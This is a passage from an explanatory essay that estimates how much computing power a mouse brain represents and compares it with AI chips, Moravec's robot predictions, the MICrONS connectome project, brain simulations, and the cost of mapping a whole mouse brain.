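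Synapses, the connections between neurons, are harder to count. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, used an ion beam to shave layers 20 nanometres thick from tiny blocks of mouse hippocampus, and photographed each new surface. They found an average of 2.1 excitatory synapses per cubic micrometre. At that density, the whole brain would have about 940 billion. That is probably too high, because the hippocampus is one of the densest regions and the team avoided cell bodies and blood vessels. A larger sample, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, contains about 523 million synapses, which would mean 230 billion for the whole brain. The true number probably lies between the two. Both estimates imply well over the 1,000 connections per neuron assumed earlier for the genome calculation, so the wiring list would be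 even longer.

Most of these synapses are quiet most of the time. Researchers calculating the energy needs of rodent cortex assume that a neuron fires about four times a second on average. Zanichelli and colleagues trace this figure to recordings from rats, in which average firing rates for populations of neurons ranged from 1.5 to 4 times a second, and rates for single neurons from 0.15 to 16. Four is the top of the range of population averages, so it is a fairly generous figure for a mouse.

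The mouse brain's power use can be estimated from the human brain's. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If 100 billion human neurons run on 20 watts, 70 million mouse neurons need about 0.014 watts. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* reports that the brain uses 8% of the body's daily energy in mice and 20% to 25% in humans.

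### From synapses to chips

The simplest estimate treats each signal that arrives at a synapse as one operation:

signals per second = number of synapses × average firing rate

At four signals a second per synapse, 230 billion synapses in a mouse's brain would carry 0.9 trillion signals a second, and 940 billion would carry 3.8 trillion. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a current AI chip, can do at least 100 trillion operations a second, which is more than 25 per signal even at the higher figure.

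A language model is a similar size by this measure. The companies with the strongest models don't publish their models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. It uses about 32 billion of them for each token, so at 100 tokens a second it does about 3.2 trillion multiplications a second, which is within the range for the mouse. These totals don't indicate what a system can do, such as writing software or finding food in the dark.

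Simulating a synaptic signal may take more than one operation, however. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 300,000 to 4 million operations a second, depending on whether the model treats it as a single point or divides it into five compartments. They estimate about 100 trillion operations a second for the whole brain, which one Blackwell Ultra can do. Memory is a tighter limit. The simulation needs one to two terabytes and the chip holds 288 gigabytes, so it would take four to eight chips, which would have to exchange signals quickly enough to keep up.

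### If one neuron is a deep network

Some neuroscientists think that even this underestimates what a neuron does. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) describes how David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested the idea. They used equations that describe how a neuron responds to its inputs to calculate its output for thousands of random inputs, then trained artificial networks to produce the same outputs. A network with a single hidden unit could match a simple neuron that only adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold, but matching a large pyramidal neuron from the cortex took seven layers of 128 units each. The pyramidal neuron's branches appear to do some of the processing themselves, combining inputs according to where and when they arrive.

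We can work out roughly what such a network costs to run. Seven layers have six gaps between them, and fully connecting the units across these gaps takes

6 × 128 × 128 ≈ 98,000 multiplications

If the network updates every millisecond, that is about 98 million a second for one neuron. This is a minimum, because it leaves out the neuron's thousands of inputs and assumes each layer uses input from a single moment, whereas the real neuron combines inputs over tens of milliseconds. If each layer used input from 30 moments, the figure would be 30 times as high.

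The table applies these figures to the mouse. It uses a figure of only 100 trillion operations a second per chip, so the chip counts are somewhat high. They account for speed but not memory.

| What counts as the brain's work | Operations per second | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per synaptic signal | 0.9–3.8 trillion | 1–4% of one |
| Each neuron simulated with one to five compartments | 20–280 trillion | 0.2–3 |
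| Each neuron in the neocortex as a deep network, one moment per layer | 840 trillion | 8 |
| Every neuron in the brain as a deep network, 30 moments per layer | 210,000 trillion | 2,100 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 200,000. The last row is almost certainly too high, since most of the mouse's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that are much simpler than pyramidal neurons. Yet even 2,100 chips would be a small cluster for a leading AI company. So if machines can't do what mice do, the reason is hardly that nobody can afford enough chips to run a mouse-sized program.

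The deep network view may well also overstate how much useful work a neuron does. Simulating the physics of a transistor may take thousands of calculations to reproduce one switch from off to on, but the transistor still contributes only one switch to the computer. Beniaguev's network likewise reproduces a neuron's output in detail, and nobody knows how much of that detail a mouse needs.

A robot that carries its own computer has far less power available than a data centre. A chip like the Blackwell Ultra draws more than a kilowatt, at least 70,000 times as much as a mouse's brain, and would drain a small robot's battery within minutes. Robots can send their images to a distant computer instead, but then they have to wait for the reply. The mouse's very large energy advantage affects where a machine can work more than what it can do.

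### Moravec's mouse

Hans Moravec had used computing power to date the arrival of animal-level robots, and enough time has passed to check the result. He started with the retina because its job was well understood. In Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points, about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
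3. The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS.

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, then applied the same scale to animals. He expected "lizardlike" robots with 5,000 MIPS by about 2010, followed by "mouselike" ones with 100,000 MIPS and "monkeylike" ones with 5 million. A passage that the Foresight Institute quotes gives 2040 as the date for robots with human intellect. If the stages are evenly spaced, mouselike robots would arrive in about 2020.

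Moravec called the scaling "a risky extrapolation", and his own estimates varied widely. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1970s he first put the human brain at one trillion operations a second by counting switching events. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion. He later got 100 trillion by scaling by volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. For a mouse, scaling by neurons gives about 7,000 MIPS and scaling by volume about 29,000, both well below the 100,000 MIPS he allowed for a mouselike robot.

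The hardware for a mouselike robot arrived early. By 2020 a video-game graphics card costing less than $1,000 could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, a hundred times what Moravec thought such a robot needed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip reaches his figure for a human brain, 100 trillion operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same figure for a mouse brain, although a human brain is about 3,000 times larger. Moravec estimated the computing needed to do the same job as the brain, while they estimated the computing needed to simulate its neurons, and this difference alone accounts for a factor of a thousand or more.

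Robots have developed more slowly than Moravec predicted. He foresaw a small robot vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home, and millions of people now own one. But he also expected that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots that could be programmed for almost any simple chore. He expected the mouselike generation to improve at these chores through practice. Its software would reward a robot for finishing quickly and penalise it for breaking things, so that it gradually favoured the methods that worked.

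This is reinforcement learning, which engineers now use to train robots. But no such household robot was on sale in 2020, and in 2026 robots still have trouble in new rooms. Moravec found that industrial customers would keep a robot only if it worked for at least six months between mistakes. The laundry robot that works alone 92% of the time falls far short of that standard.

Moravec was right to stress hardware in the 1970s. As late as 1980, the Stanford Cart, a robot with a camera, took five hours to find its way across 30 metres because each image needed so much calculation. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Robots were still missing something after hardware passed Moravec's estimate for the mouse, as McCarthy would have predicted. But much of their progress since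 has come from training on more data rather than from a new theory.

Moravec's estimate also covers only the computing power needed to run a brain, not to produce one. The mouse's brain came from evolution and months of experience. A language model that runs on a few chips may have needed thousands of them for months of training. A shortage of computing power could therefore still be partly holding robots back, if finding the right program takes far more computing than running it. We can't estimate how much computing that search would take for a mouse, because nobody has yet found such a program. Computing power limits what a machine could do with good enough software, but it is a poor measure of the machine's intelligence.

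### The MICrONS programme

One way to get the program would be to copy it from the mouse. In 2016 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a programme meant to improve machine learning by studying the wiring of the cortex.

One of its projects was Ariadne, a $28 million effort led by David Cox of Harvard. MIT Technology Review's *Searching Rat Brains for Clues on How to Make Smarter Machines* (2016) reports that his team had rats play video games that tested their vision, watched their neurons' activity through new microscopes, and reconstructed the wiring from slices of brain 30 nanometres thick. Cox hoped to make deep learning need fewer labelled examples and to stop small changes to a photograph from fooling it, as when a program mistook an altered picture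 of the magazine's editor for an ostrich.

The programme's best-known result came in 2025 from a different group of laboratories, working on a mouse. Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine recorded neurons in the mouse's visual cortex while it watched films and YouTube clips (Lab Manager). The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the same cubic millimetre of tissue into very thin slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice. Andreas Tolias, who co-led the project, said the data are unique because one experiment captured both structure and function (Princeton University, 2025). More than 150 scientists worked on the project for over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse*.

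The map covers about 120,000 neurons in 0.2% of the brain's volume, and people have checked only a small part of it. By January 2025 they had corrected a little over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. This gave about 500,000 verified connections out of the 523 million synapses the software had detected. The map is a record of one animal's wiring, so it does not behave or learn.

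This was a great success as neuroscience. David Markowitz, who had coordinated the work at IARPA, compared it to the Human Genome Project and called it the first platform for studying structure and function "at scales necessary to understand intelligence". But no machine learning method in wide use appears to have come from the programme. Language models can now learn a task from a few examples, which was one of Cox's aims, but engineers achieved this mainly through larger models and more pretraining. So far the programme has gained more from machine learning than it has contributed, because nobody could have traced so many neurons without deep learning.

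The map may still prove useful to engineers, since the main results are only a year old, but it contains far more detail than they would want. The genomic bottleneck implies that much of a mouse's wiring follows from short rules, and the map lists half a billion synapses without identifying those rules.

### A model that predicts the visual cortex

The MICrONS data also helped researchers to model the cortex without knowing its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 and trained on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural films. The network has four parts:

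1. The first uses the position of the mouse's pupil to work out what image falls on its retina.
2. The second keeps track of the mouse's behaviour, such as how fast it is running.
3. The third, called the core, turns this information into a general description of what the visual cortex is doing.
4. The last converts the description into a prediction for each recorded neuron.

Wang's team trained one network core on data from eight mice. For a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the rest of the network, which gave more accurate predictions than training a whole network on that mouse alone. This is another use of pretraining, and it works because the visual cortex is organised similarly across mice.

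The network could also predict responses to kinds of images that were not in its training films. Its simulated neurons responded most strongly to the same pattern angles and positions as the real ones. It matched the cortex much more closely than the networks in the Mouse vs. AI contest, whose neural alignment was about 0.15, but those networks were not trained on brain recordings. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Wang's team adjusted theirs for noise in the recordings.

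Researchers can use the model to try thousands of images in a day and then test only the most interesting ones on a living mouse. But the model reproduces only activity in the visual cortex. It receives the real mouse's eye movements and running speed as input, so it doesn't decide where to look or whether to run. After being trained on recordings, it learns nothing from the films it is shown.

Zanichelli and colleagues would call this a simulation rather than an emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could write a convincing new entry, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up.

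### The mouse cortex on a supercomputer

A simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku went further toward reproducing internal causes. It covers the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses (Allen Institute) in 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Researchers from both institutions worked on it. Each neuron is modeled as a branching tree of compartments, and the program calculates how ions flow and voltage changes in each compartment.

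Liarokapis (2025), in *Simulation of How Brain Works*, reports that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. Fugaku can do more than 400 quadrillion operations a second, as GeekWire notes. If the program used the whole machine at full speed, then a second of activity cost up to

32 × 4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about 130,000 times what Zanichelli and colleagues allow for a second of the entire mouse brain. The gap reflects how much more computation it takes to follow ions through every branch of a neuron than to treat the neuron as a few simple parts. It doesn't reflect a disagreement between rival groups, since Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute worked on both the simulation and the report.

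The simulation reproduces the cortex at rest. It has no eyes, whiskers or body, and leaves out the cerebellum and other regions, which together hold nearly nine-tenths of a mouse's neurons. The team didn't give it a task, so it showed no behaviour and had nothing to learn. The University of Electro-Communications expects researchers to use it to study how damage spreads through the brain in diseases such as Alzheimer's and epilepsy. Arkhipov called it "a technical milestone" and said it gives confidence that larger models are achievable.

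The model's wiring is probably a greater weakness than its missing body. Nobody has a complete map of a mouse's cortex, so the team built the model from databases of cell types and connections. The Blue Brain Project, which simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, had inferred its wiring from the shapes and positions of neurons, and the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a brain is realistic only in a statistical sense. The objection still applies when a model matches recorded activity, because many different settings can produce similar activity. For example, the Allen Institute's earlier model of mouse visual cortex matched recorded firing rates well, but a later study found that its electrical currents were wrong, and the researchers had to adjust connection strengths and add feedback.

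Work on fruit flies suggests that accurate wiring may matter more than detailed neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Shiu and colleagues (2024) with more than 127,000 very simple neurons, connected according to a map of a real fly's brain. Shiu's team had to adjust only one number, the strength of a synapse. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, such as which neurons the fly needs to extend its mouthparts, 91% agreed with experiments. The model had no body either, but it reproduced which signals lead to which actions. A similar model of a mouse would require a map of its whole brain.

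### What a whole mouse brain map would take

The largest complete maps of adult brains are still those of flies. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that the map of a male fly, which covers about 150,000 neurons, took about four years, and that the researchers hope to eventually use the same methods on mice. A mouse brain is about 6,500 times larger than a fly's, according to E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops cheaper mapping methods.

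*Scaling up connectomics*, a plan from the British research charity Wellcome, recommends mapping the whole mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. The slowest and most expensive part would be correcting the mapping software's mistakes by hand, which would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology available at the time of publication. This figure is plausible, because correcting one map of a fly's brain took 33 person-years, and 6,500 times as much work would take about 215,000.

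Imaging is also a huge job. In the US, a project led by the Allen Institute is using two electron microscopes with 91 beams each to image up to 10 cubic millimetres in five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 40 to 50 such microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in the same time. At the current project's pace, it would take about 90, so they may be counting on faster imaging. At high resolution, the images would fill about an exabyte, or a million one-terabyte disks, before compression.

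The cost of mapping a mouse brain is uncertain, and Wellcome wants early investment in the key technologies partly to narrow that uncertainty. Recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, down from about $16,500 for the first worm map. At that rate, a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. The price could be higher because mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, or much lower if software can correct its own mistakes. Recent programs already make far fewer errors, and E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins so that a computer can match up broken pieces. For comparison, the US government's main programme for developing these methods, which began in 2023, has a budget of $150 million over five years.

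Even a perfect map would leave out much of what a working copy needs. Electron microscopes show where synapses are but reveal little about the molecules that determine their strength and speed. Researchers would normally fill such gaps with recordings from the living brain, but light scatters in tissue, so they can record individual neurons optically only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. They would have to study smaller animals, such as flies and fish, to learn how structure determines activity, then apply the result to the mouse. Wellcome's timetable covers only the map, so a working copy would come later, if at all. Zador and his co-authors will probably have to develop their structured starting weights without a complete mouse brain to copy.
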